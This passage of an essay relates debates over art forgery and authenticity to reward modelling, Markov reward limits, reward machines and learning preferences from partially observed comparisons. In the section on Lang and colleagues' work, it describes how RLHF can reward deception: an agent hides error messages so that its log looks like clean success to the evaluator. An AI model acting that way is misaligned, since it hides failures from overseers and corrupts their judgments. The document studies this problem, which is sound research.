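This helps explain how critics could misread *Emmaus* by treating it as a seventeenth-century picture, but it gives less reason to prefer originals to perfect copies. A faithful copyist usually wants people to see the copy the same way they see the original, and if they do, the copy will seem just as serene or violent.

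Dutton gives history a larger role. He imagines a man called Smith who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, especially by the pianist's speed. Then a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm disappears, although the recording sounds the same. On Koestler's view, Smith is being a snob. Dutton thinks Smith has learned something important about what he was admiring, because he had believed that the pianist played that fast.

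Dutton generalizes from this case, arguing that every work of art is partly a performance, in that someone did something with particular materials under particular constraints. People cannot judge whether a performance succeeds unless they know what kind of performance it is, so they need to know something about a work's origin to appreciate it properly. A forgery is wrong as art because it misrepresents what the artist achieved.

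His example from painting is the Madonna's clothes. Italian painters of the fifteenth century had to give her a red robe and a blue cloak, which made it hard to balance warm and cool colors. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and toned it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colors but will not see that the painters were solving a problem.

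Dutton also discusses a case imagined by the philosopher John Dewey, in which people enjoy an object as a primitive artifact and then learn that it was an accident of nature. Dutton says they could still call it angular or jagged, but no longer witty or economical, because those words describe what somebody did.

He thinks this account explains forgery better than Lessing's appeal to originality. Van Meegeren's faces have heavy lids and sunken eyes that Vermeer never painted, so in one sense the forgeries are quite original. Similarly, a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed in advance misleads his audience about what he is doing, even though every note is his own.

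Dutton's theory also limits how much the artist's name should matter. He thinks that if Shelley turned out to have written some decent stanzas by Keats, they would need no serious reappraisal, because the achievement would be much the same. If an ordinary piece by Beethoven turned out to be by Spohr, a lesser composer, it might count as outstanding, but only relative to Spohr's other work. So Dutton supports valuing a painting for what its maker did much more than for the maker's name. A collector who wants a weak sketch only because Picasso signed it may still be a snob in Koestler's sense.

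One objection is that this concern for achievement is merely a European habit. Dutton accepts that critics in China have traditionally paid less attention to individual artists, but replies that they could still care whether an artist carved a stone or a brook wore it smooth, and whether a composition was new or copied. This fits the finding that Indian participants put a premium on an original painting, though a smaller one than Americans did.

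Dutton's boldest claim is that the concept of art includes a reference to origins, so anyone who thinks forgery makes no difference is attacking the idea of art. This seems too quick, because a person could give up that concept and simply enjoy attractive surfaces. Dutton would then have shown only that this person is not doing what most people call appreciating art. To show that the person is missing something worth having, Dutton has to rely on cases like Smith's.

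### A copy that nobody could ever tell apart

A hard case for all these arguments is a copy so exact that nobody will ever see a difference, however long they train. Koestler and Lessing have no difficulty with it, because they think the copy is as beautiful as the original.

Goodman has the most trouble, because his argument depends on the chance of learning to see a difference. His first reply is that nobody could prove this is impossible. An instrument might compare the colors of the two canvases, but it would have to do so at every point, under every kind of light and from every angle. It would also have to be at least as sensitive as any human eye could ever become.

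In his second reply, Goodman supposes that such a proof exists and does remove the aesthetic difference. Whether the pictures differ aesthetically would then depend on the proof, which nobody can find by looking at them. He says this hardly supports the view that only looking counts.

The second reply may embarrass Koestler, but it does not help the owner of the original. She wants to know whether she has a reason to prefer her painting to the copy. Goodman's reason gets weaker as the evidence that the copy is perfect gets stronger, and it would disappear if she became certain that there was nothing more to see.

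Dutton's argument does not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on perceiving a difference. Even if Smith never heard the engineers' work in the recording, he would still be wrong about what the pianist did. Likewise, composing a picture, as Vermeer did, is a different achievement from reproducing it with a copying machine, however similar the canvases look.

When Dutton presented a draft in 1977, Walton commented that if God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon was too easy to be much of an achievement. Dutton took this to mean that people admire great art partly because they know how limited human beings are. Copying a canvas perfectly by pressing a button on a machine would also be too easy to be much of an achievement.

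However, an openly labeled copy does not misrepresent anything. A person looking at it can admire the arrangement of light and know that it was Vermeer's. Dutton has explained why the copyist deserves less credit than Vermeer, but not why a person who wants to appreciate Vermeer's achievement needs to see the original.

The philosopher Gregory Currie separates these two questions. In *An Ontology of Art* (1989), he rejects the view that only appearance counts. One consequence, as *The Vanity of Small Differences* summarizes it, is that a work can be artistically better than another simply because it is a greater achievement. But Currie also defends what he calls the transferability thesis, that a copy of a painting can be as aesthetically valuable as the original if there is no perceptible difference between them, setting deception aside. Bertamini and Blakemore describe this thesis in *Seeing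 a Work of Art Indirectly* (2019).

The two claims are compatible if the achievement belongs to the work and a painting, like a novel, can have more than one copy. On that view, the critics were right to change their minds about *Emmaus*, because it wasn't the work they thought they were looking at, but someone with a perfect copy of a genuine Vermeer has everything that matters aesthetically. So on Currie's position, history affects the value of art, but this doesn't support the owner's attachment to her own canvas.

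Ordinary opinion is divided too. Bertamini and Blakemore asked 246 people to imagine traveling to see a painting they loved and finding only a perfect reproduction on view. About 49% would not consider seeing the reproduction, 14% would pay the full ticket price, and the rest wanted a discount. People were also asked to imagine mistaking the reproduction for the original. About a third said the experience would be the same, but 21% said it would be completely worthless.

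That 21% put no value on an experience that would have felt genuine at the time, so they apparently cared about the painting itself and not only about their own state of mind. The respondents were mostly students, their friends and their families, and they were answering about an imaginary case. People may behave differently in a real museum. In one study that Bertamini and Blakemore cite, visitors to the Metropolitan Museum rated nine paintings, shown as originals, slides or images on a screen. The ratings were broadly similar, although some were higher for the originals.

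### Does contagion debunk the preference?

Even if there are good reasons for preferring originals, people may prefer them for bad ones. The experiments suggest that contagion is part of the reason, so a critic might argue as follows:

1. People prefer original paintings partly because they believe that something of the artist has passed into the canvas.
2. Nothing of the artist has passed into it, at least in the sense they have in mind.
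3. A preference that rests on a false belief is unjustified.
4. So, to that extent, the preference for originals is unjustified.

In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher reply that contagion is not clearly irrational, even if psychologists call it magical thinking. They draw on the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that being in the presence of the real thing is an aesthetic experience in its own right, rooted in the sense of touch. She compares it to emotions that attach to one object and do not transfer to a substitute. Love is one such emotion, and few people would call a man irrational for refusing to accept an exact double of the wife he loves.

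Liao and colleagues also tested whether contagion affects judgments of artistic quality, since earlier experiments had mostly been about money. They surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of six tapestries by Grayson Perry at Temple Newsam House in Leeds. Perry had designed the tapestries in Photoshop, and computer-controlled looms in Belgium had woven eight copies of each. Visitors rated the tapestries' artistic quality from 1 to 7 and said how much they agreed with statements such as "Each tapestry contains the true essence of Grayson Perry."

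Visitors who agreed more strongly with these statements rated the tapestries' artistic quality higher, by about 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. The figure was almost the same, 0.23, in an online survey of 199 Americans. Thinking of the tapestries as unique made a difference of 0.41 points online but no reliable difference in the museum.

These are only correlations. The researchers tried to change people's beliefs by telling half of them about the looms and the eight copies before they rated the tapestries, and the other half afterwards. The timing had no reliable effect on how much of Perry's essence people saw in the tapestries. So people who already admired a tapestry may have been readier to say it contained the artist's essence.

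The answers also raise doubts about the critic's first premise. Perry did not weave the tapestries, but visitors who were told this at the start still averaged 4.9 out of 7 on the statements about his essence. Surely not all of them thought he had left something behind by touching the wool. Some may have meant only that the tapestries expressed his personality, which could well be true.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether it is reasonable to value authenticity, but they think anyone who dismisses the effect as irrational has to explain why it is so common. Mistakes can also be common, so the stronger reply is that the preference does not come only from contagion. For example, people put a low value on the copied painting of a covered bridge because the copyist had achieved less, which is close to what Dutton recommends.

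The critic has a better case against the part of the preference that does depend on contact. People bid less for a well-liked celebrity's sweater if it had been sterilized, even though the celebrity had still worn it. Buyers who cared only about the sweater's history should have bid the same amount. These buyers seem to have wanted a residue, and if they believed it carried something of the celebrity's character, they were probably wrong.

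A painting's owner can avoid this mistake by accepting that nothing of the painter remains in the canvas, and still care that the painter worked on it. Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, has suggested that if the *Mona Lisa* burned, people might rather see its ashes than a copy. The ashes would not look like the painting or show Leonardo's skill, so Koestler, Goodman and Dutton would all struggle to explain this preference. It makes sense only if a connection with a particular object can matter in itself. Even if some people are confused about that connection, it does not follow that nobody should value it.

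### What a correct valuation needs to know

The philosophers disagree about whether the original is worth more because they disagree about which facts count.

| Position | What a correct valuation depends on | A copy nobody could ever tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Koestler | Appearance | As good as the original |
| Lessing | Appearance for beauty, art history for artistic merit | As beautiful, but not original |
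| Goodman | Appearance, as a viewer could learn to see it | Different only while there may be something to learn |
| Walton | Appearance, seen in the correct category | Expresses the same thing if the category is the same |
| Dutton | Appearance and what the maker did | A different and usually lesser achievement |
| Currie | Appearance and how the artist arrived at the work | As good aesthetically, because it shares the original's achievement |

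On Koestler's view, a photograph that captured everything visible in a painting would give a reward model all the information it needed. The model would be right to score the original and the perfect copy equally, and the owner who valued them at 10 and 1 would be mistaken, at least about their aesthetic value.

On Goodman's view, the model would need accurate attributions during training, just as the experts needed to know which pictures were van Meegerens. Once it could detect every relevant difference, it could judge a new picture by its appearance. The attributions would help it detect those differences, but they would not add value to a canvas that looked exactly like another one.

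On Dutton's view, a model needs information about how each object was made when it scores the object, because identical photographs can show the results of different achievements. Currie's view also requires this information, but only to identify the work, so a faithful copy would keep the original's aesthetic score. Neither gives a formula for how large the difference between two achievements should be. A label alone would not be enough for either view, because it can be wrong. *Emmaus* was labeled "Vermeer" for eight years, and a model that had learned to value Vermeer's achievement perfectly would have credited van Meegeren's painting with it.

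## Can a reward function depend on history at all?

A reward function can depend on history if it receives the relevant part of that history as input. Reinforcement learning researchers have proved that the most common kind of reward function cannot express some goals that depend on earlier events. This limitation comes from the function's form rather than from missing inputs, and adding memory removes it.

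### Same input, same score

A reward function whose only input is a photograph has to give the same score to identical photographs of an original painting and its perfect copy. This is true of any such function, from a one-line formula to the largest neural network. Adding randomness doesn't help distinguish them, because both paintings then have the same chance of getting any given score.

The best such a model can do is compromise. Suppose the painting's owner rates canvases directly, giving each original 10 and each copy 1, and half the canvases are originals. The model has to choose a single score s for the identical photographs, and its mean squared error is

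½(10 − s)² + ½(1 − s)²

The mean squared error is smallest at s = 5.5, where the model overrates each copy by 4.5 and underrates each original by 4.5. The error is then 4.5² = 20.25.

If a fraction p of the canvases are originals, the best score is 1 + 9p and the error is 81p(1 − p). With one original for every nine copies, the score is 1.9 and the error is only 7.29. A developer might take the low error as a sign of a better model, but the model underrates every original by 8.1.

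The compromise is a reasonable response to uncertainty. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines the reward for a belief as the average reward over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probabilities. For someone who thinks a canvas is equally likely to be the original or the copy, that average is 5.5. This is a fair value for a gamble between the two, but neither canvas is worth 5.5 to the owner.

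### What a Markov reward cannot express

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a series of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to another state. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on anything before it. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Markov rewards are popular partly because they make planning easier. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that they suit dynamic programming, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

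In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which goals a designer can convey to a learning agent through Markov rewards alone. The goal could be a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each of these three kinds includes some goals that no Markov reward can express.

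Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. For example, suppose a robot hangs either a landscape or a portrait in each of two rooms, and Alice wants one of each, in either order. In the second room, the robot's state doesn't include what it hung in the first.

Let L₁ and P₁ be the rewards for hanging a landscape or a portrait in the first room, and L₂ and P₂ the rewards in the second room, after any discount for coming later. Alice needs the totals L₁ + P₂ and P₁ + L₂ both to be higher than L₁ + L₂ and P₁ + P₂. But

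(L₁ + P₂) + (P₁ + L₂) = (L₁ + L₂) + (P₁ + P₂)

Whatever numbers the reward function assigns, the two good outcomes have the same combined reward as the two bad ones, so at least one good outcome gets no more reward than one of the bad ones.

Choosing a direction on a grid and continuing to move that way is a goal with the same problem, if the state contains only the agent's position. Abel and colleagues also developed an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike.

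### When preferences fit a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They started with preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their five axioms are the standard conditions for rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed:

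1. **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
4. **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

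These four axioms guarantee that a utility function u gives every history a number that represents the person's preferences. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

So an agent can be rational in the ordinary sense even if its reward depends on the entire past. Such a reward is hard to compute in practice, because doing so may require a memory of everything that has happened.

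A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If someone prefers one future to another, putting the same event t before both must multiply the strength of that preference by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event. The event can therefore weaken the preference, erase it or leave it unchanged, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward represents them, provided the discount can vary from step to step.

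Alice's preferences about the two rooms break the fifth axiom. If the first room has a landscape, she wants a portrait in the second, and vice versa. This isn't irrational, and values that depend on an object's history often work the same way.

### One bit of memory

Suppose a robot is in a gallery with an original painting on the wall and a perfect copy in an open crate. During the day, a technician may swap them while the robot watches. At closing time, the robot has to put one canvas in the safe, and the owner wants it to be the original. The robot's view at closing time is the same whether or not the technician swapped them, with one canvas on the wall and one in the crate.

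If the state contains only the current view, the reward for saving the canvas on the wall must be the same whether or not a swap occurred. With even odds of a swap, the best compromise is again 5.5. The reward for saving the canvas in the crate is also 5.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer one canvas over the other.

The standard fix is to add memory to the state. Here a single bit, m, is enough. It starts at 0 and flips whenever someone swaps the canvases, so a second swap returns it to 0.

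| View at closing time | m | Reward for saving the wall canvas | Reward for saving the crate canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One canvas on the wall, one in the crate | 0 (not swapped) | 10 | 1 |
| One canvas on the wall, one in the crate | 1 (swapped) | 1 | 10 |

The reward is now 10 − 9m for saving the wall canvas and 1 + 9m for saving the crate canvas. Both depend only on the current state, because the state now includes m, so the reward is Markov again. Adding m doubles the number of states. The same method solves Alice's problem if the robot stores which picture it hung in the first room.

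Researchers have studied rewards that depend on history since at least 1996. That year, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* presented an algorithm that converts a decision problem with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable form, into an equivalent problem with Markov rewards.

A more recent tool is the reward machine. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, describe it as a finite set of internal states with a fixed starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events happen, and a rule for the reward on each move. A separate labeling function turns the agent's raw experience into events such as "swap". The bit in the gallery is a reward machine with two internal states.

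*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) gives a longer example in which an agent finds a treasure map, hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it to a jeweler. These steps earn 10, 25, 90 and 35 in turn. If the agent sells the map to the first jeweler instead of looking for the treasure, it earns 60, so the reward for visiting that shop depends on what the agent has already done. Rens and Raskin proved that combining the machine's internal state with the environment's state gives an ordinary Markov problem in which each strategy keeps its original expected reward.

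An ordinary reward machine has finitely many internal states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. If a chair gained value each time a famous owner sat in it, the machine could track the increases only up to some fixed number of sittings. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that need counting. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of representing goals and list eight, including reward machines, as more expressive than Markov reward.

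### Learning which events matter

The gallery's designer knew in advance that swaps mattered, but a learned reward model has to learn from feedback which past events people care about. People do care about past events when they judge behavior.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 people whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully. The agent moved around a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and could collect apples and garbage. Participants based their judgments on 12 features of its behavior. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, which a single frame can show. But they also often relied on sequences of actions. Some cared whether the agent had picked up garbage before taking an apple, which a single frame of the agent holding the apple can't show. Some thought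 it was acceptable to enter a neighbor's orchard if the neighbor had entered the agent's first.

Blair and colleagues used a large language model as the reward model and gave it each complete trajectory as text, so it could take the order of events into account. A reward model for a chat assistant can also take the order of earlier messages into account if they are in the prompt. The theorems about Markov rewards are much less of an obstacle for such models than they might seem.

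Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built reward models that learn what to store. At each step, the model updates a hidden state h from the previous one and the latest state and action, then uses it to calculate the reward:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), and total reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁)

It learns both the update rule δ and the reward function R from scores for whole trajectories, without labels showing which events to store or how much reward each step earned.

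One of their tasks closely resembles the gallery. An agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone, but its visible state contains only its position. A model without memory predicted the total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, while three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. When the researchers plotted the hidden states of the best design, those from before and after the agent collected the key fell into separate groups, so the model had learned to track whether the agent had the key.

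The scores in these experiments came from a program rather than from people. To imitate human mistakes, Early and colleagues shuffled some of the scores among trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to shuffle at least 30% before their best design did as badly as the memoryless model did with unshuffled scores. *Preference Transformer* (2023) offers some evidence from human feedback. It describes a model that learned from people's choices between pairs of trajectory segments. The model's rewards can depend on earlier steps, and agents trained with them solved navigation, movement and robot-arm tasks.

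Other researchers learn the reward machine itself. Hyde and Santos look for reward conflicts, in which the same action in the same state leads to the same next state but earns a different reward. In the gallery, a conflict arises when saving the wall canvas earns 10 on one day and 1 on another. Their method starts with two internal states and adds more until the machine accounts for every conflict. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows which trajectories contain enough information to recover the machine without observed rewards or labeled events.

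Designers can also describe the task in words. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a large language model turns the description into a reward machine, and the system calculates rewards from its belief about the machine's current state. This is useful when the agent sees only part of an event. If the gallery robot assigns an 80% probability to having glimpsed a swap, the expected reward for saving the wall canvas is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

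### A swap before the task began

Now suppose the technician may have swapped the canvases on Monday night, and the robot first switches on at the gallery on Tuesday. The bit m still starts at 0, but 0 now means only that nobody has swapped the canvases since the robot started. If there was a 50% chance of a swap on Monday, a robot that treats 0 as "the original is on the wall" will save the copy half the time.

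A larger memory doesn't help. Suppose one Tuesday begins with the original on the wall and another begins with the copy, and the two days are otherwise the same. The robot's memory starts with the same value on both days and receives the same input at every step, so it updates in the same way and has the same contents at closing time. The invariance argument then applies to the robot's whole recorded history, as it did to a single photograph, and the best score for each canvas is again 5.5.

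The learned models have the same limit. Early and colleagues reset the hidden state to a fixed value at the start of every task. The method of Hyde and Santos could add internal states forever and still not account for two identical Tuesdays ending with different rewards. To a learner, Monday's swap looks like random noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces machines that allow random rewards, and one of these could represent the result as an even chance of 10 or 1. That would describe the robot's uncertainty correctly, but the robot still couldn't use it to work out which canvas to save.

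Memory remains useful if the robot starts with some information. Suppose the gallery's records justify 90% confidence that the original is on the wall on Tuesday morning. The canvas on the wall then has an expected value of 9.1. If the robot watches a swap at noon, the expected value of the canvas now on the wall falls to 1.9. Memory lets the robot update its morning belief correctly, but that belief had to come from the records.

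Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does, so an owner who watched the swap can supply rewards that reflect it, even though the robot can't work out those rewards from its own observations. But their framework defines every goal as a preference over somebody's observations. If the technician was alone and left no evidence, the robot and the owner each observe the same things whether or not the canvases were swapped. No preference in the framework can then distinguish the two cases, though the owner may still care which canvas is which.

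A reward function can, in principle, represent what she cares about. If the state included a variable for who or what made the painting on the wall, the reward could be 10 if it was the painter and 1 if it was the copying machine. This reward would be Markov because the painting's origin would be part of the current state. But the model has no direct access to that variable. It can receive only evidence of events before the task, including any physical traces in the canvas. Whether people's comparisons would reveal the two values is a separate problem.

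A reward function can score canvases more accurately if its input includes evidence of their history. Suppose half the canvases are originals, as before, but each now comes with a label that is right 95% of the time. The best scores are then 9.55 for a canvas labeled "original" and 1.45 for one labeled "copy", and the mean squared error falls from 20.25 to about 3.85. Without the label or some other evidence, no function of the photograph can get below 20.25.

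## Can human comparisons reveal how much people care about origin?

Comparisons can reveal how much people care about origin only if evaluators hold different beliefs about the origins of different objects. The procedure that fits the reward model must also have access to those beliefs. An evaluator who can't tell an original from a copy has to guess which one she is looking at, so her choice depends on that guess as well as on how much she values each.

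### Choosing on the basis of a belief

Comparisons are very informative when evaluators see everything that matters to them. The logistic function σ gives a different probability for each difference in value, so how often people pick A over B determines the difference between their values for A and B. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can work out every value except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect any choice.

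Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what the learner can work out when evaluators see only part of what happened, a situation in which they also show that RLHF can reward deception. In their model, the evaluator receives an observation and forms a belief about which history produced it. She averages the values of the possible histories, weighted by that belief, and compares the averages:

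P(o preferred to o′) = σ(V(o) − V(o′)), where V(o) = Σ B(h | o) × G(h)

Here G(h) is the value of history h, and B(h | o) is the probability she assigns to h after seeing observation o. The full formula also includes a factor for how consistently she picks the better option, and this factor is 1 in the examples below. Her beliefs don't have to be accurate, but the probabilities she assigns to the histories after each observation must add up to 1.

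The belief matrix B is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. Suppose an evaluator sees some paintings with a certificate of authenticity and others without. As before, an original is worth 10 to her and a perfect copy 1.

| What she sees | Belief that the painter made it | Belief that a machine copied it | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no papers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
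| Photograph and certificate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.55 |

### Paintings without papers

If developers show her only photographs without papers, the belief matrix has only its first row, and every painting is worth 5.5 to her. She can still compare a painting with something else, such as a framed poster worth 3. She picks the painting with probability σ(2.5), or about 92%, so the learner can tell that it is worth 2.5 more than the poster. But very different people would make the same choices:

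| Evaluator | Original | Copy | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers originals | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Doesn't care about origin | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Prefers copies | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Detests copies | 100 | −89 | 5.5 |

Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem describes this problem in general. A value function G̃ fits the choices exactly as well as the true function G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where B·G′ = 0

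The constant c raises or lowers every value equally. G′ changes the values of particular histories without changing the evaluator's average for any observation, and some reward function must be able to produce that change by assigning rewards to individual states. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes, which Lang and colleagues write as ker B ∩ im Γ. For the paintings, these changes add t to the original's value and subtract t from the copy's. The average stays the same because 0.5t − 0.5t = 0, so more comparisons can't narrow down t.

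In one of their examples, which has the same structure, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can switch off error messages before it starts, but a successful installation produces the same log either way. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function can fit those choices perfectly while giving an enormous reward to success with error messages off, as long as it gives a low enough reward to success with them on.

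In another example, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent installed a package silently or skipped it, but the learner can still determine the value of each. It works out the value of skipping from other histories that the evaluator can identify, which leaves only one unknown. The same approach works for paintings. If developers also show openly labeled copies, and the evaluator believes the labels, the learner finds that a copy is worth 1. A painting that is equally likely to be an original or a copy is worth 5.5, so an original must be worth 2 × 5.5 − 1 = 10.

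### What a certificate adds

A certificate can reveal the gap even if the evaluator is never sure of any painting's origin. She values a painting with a certificate at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55, which is 4.05 more than one without papers. She therefore picks it with probability σ(4.05), or about 98.3%. The learner works backwards from that frequency to the difference of 4.05, then divides by the change in her belief:

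gap = 4.05 / (0.95 − 0.50) = 9

Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that she trusts the certificate completely. It then divides by 0.50 instead of 0.45 and infers a gap of 8.1, with the original worth 9.55 and the copy 1.45. These values fit all of her choices, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

Her choices reveal only the product of how much she cares about origin and how much the certificate changes her belief that the object is original. A gap of 9 and a change of 0.45 give 4.05, but so do a gap of 4.5 and a change of 0.9, or a gap of 40.5 and a change of 0.1. A skeptic who cares deeply about originals can therefore make the same choices as a trusting person who cares much less.

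Economists who infer preferences from behavior have a similar difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of machine learning and explains that in both fields, many different reward functions can explain the same behavior. Lang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a learner can't infer both what a person values and how they choose without further assumptions.

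The learner therefore needs separate evidence of what evaluators believe. Developers could ask them how likely each painting is to be authentic, or let them bet small sums on it. Because the payoffs of a bet are known, developers can infer an evaluator's belief from the bets she accepts.

Collecting more comparisons does not make up for errors in the beliefs a learner reconstructs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* gives an upper bound on the error in a learned reward when the learner reconstructs beliefs from an imperfect model. One part of the bound shrinks with more comparisons, but the part that comes from errors in those beliefs does not. In the certificate example, the learner that assumes complete trust would still infer 8.1 after a million comparisons.

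Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief matrix causes an error in the inferred values that is at most proportional to it. The multiplier depends on how different the matrix's rows are. If the learner thinks the certificate raised her belief to 0.94 instead of 0.95, it infers a gap of 9.2 instead of 9. If a weaker certificate raised her belief only from 0.50 to 0.52, the difference in value would be 0.18, and a learner that put the new belief at 0.51 would infer a gap of 18.

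Very strong evidence has a different drawback. If she knows for certain which painting is the original, she has an 88% chance of picking it in all of 1,000 independent choices. A gap of 90 would produce the same record, so the learner could tell only that the gap is large. A document that raised her belief that a painting is the original from 0.50 to 0.60 would be more useful. She would pick the painting with the document about 71% of the time, and from 1,000 choices the learner could usually estimate the gap to within about 1.4 of its true value of 9, if it knew her beliefs exactly.

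This calculation assumes that people choose less consistently as two values get closer, in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't behave like this, but they consider the assumption optimistic, so they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

Lang and colleagues also simulated their software examples, using choice probabilities from an artificial evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the best behavior in four settings. A version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. The correction can therefore work when someone supplies the right belief matrix, but the simulations do not test whether anyone could obtain that matrix for real evaluators.

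### Unread certificates and attractive ones

The calculation also assumes that evaluators read the certificate. Suppose half of them never open it and give the painting even odds. They pick it 50% of the time and the others pick it 98.3% of the time, so overall it is picked about 74% of the time. A learner that treats everyone as having read the certificate infers a gap of only 2.3. If it is given the fraction who didn't, it can recover the 98.3% and then the gap of 9. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under some conditions, a learner given only the probability that evaluators see each observation can still work out the choices they would make after each one.

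Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, treats attention as a matter of degree. The log-odds of a choice, which in the Bradley-Terry model equal the difference in value, become

log-odds = η + β × (difference in value)

where β measures how much attention the evaluator pays to the difference and η is a tendency to favor one option anyway, for instance because its format is familiar. Some comparisons are hard because the options are close in value. Others are hard because the difference is large but difficult to notice. Both can produce choices near 50–50, which the Bradley-Terry model interprets as nearly equal values. More attention would help with an unread certificate, but not with a perfect copy that has no papers.

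Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate value, attention and these default tendencies. Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In his example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. In each pair, most people choose the better option, but they are far more attentive when comparing B with C. B therefore beats C by a very wide margin, and the fitted model ranks B above A. The same problem could arise with paintings if evaluators studied the papers for some pairs and only glanced at them for others.

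He also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained more cycles, which are patterns that no single set of scores can reproduce, than chance would explain. Uneven attention would cause cycles, but so could disagreement between voters.

A certificate can also add value because someone might like having an official document or expect it to raise the resale price. If that is worth 1 to the evaluator, the difference between a painting with a certificate and one without rises from 4.05 to 5.05, and the learner infers a gap of 11.2 instead of 9. Comparing two paintings that both have the same kind of certificate would avoid this error. Suppose a certificate from a less respected expert raises her belief only to 0.70. She values that painting at 7.3 plus 1 for the document, and the one with the better certificate at 9.55 plus 1. The extra 1 cancels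 out, and dividing the remaining difference of 2.25 by the 0.25 difference in belief gives 9. The method fails if the better certificate also adds more to the resale price.

A certificate of authorship also provides little evidence about other parts of an object's past. Suppose a painting without papers could be the painter's own work, an assistant's copy or a machine's copy, and the evaluator thinks the two kinds of copy are equally likely. A certificate makes both less likely, but still equally likely. The comparisons can then reveal how much more she values the painter's own work than the average copy, but not whether she minds a machine's copy more than an assistant's. To learn that, the learner would also need evidence that changes her beliefs about whether a copy was made by an assistant or a machine.

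### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, developers hide who or what made each option. This guards against bias, as does the MT-Bench instruction to ignore the assistants' names, but it also removes the variation in belief that the certificate created. If two paintings look the same and neither has papers, every row of the belief matrix is the same, and we cannot recover the difference in value between original and copy.

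When the options look different, evaluators may guess who made them. Suppose a reader values a poem 5 points more if a person wrote it. She sees two unsigned poems of equal quality and thinks there is a 70% chance that a person wrote the first and a 30% chance that a person wrote the second. The first is then worth (0.7 − 0.3) × 5 = 2 points more to her, so she picks it about 88% of the time. The reward model is trained only on the words, so it learns to score the first poem's style higher. Even if a person wrote the second poem, the model will give it a lower score because it sounds machine-written.

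Blind comparison is appropriate if preferring a particular author is a bias, as Koestler thought, but it discards necessary evidence if people have good reasons to care who made something. To measure how much authorship matters, developers could run the same comparisons twice, once blind and once with names that evaluators trust. The difference in choices would show how much weight people put on authorship beyond the effect of any guesses they made about it in the blind comparisons.

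### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features. An evaluator looking at a painting judges how strongly each feature is present, and the painting's value is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. This is more realistic than expecting her to assign a probability to every possible history of the painting.

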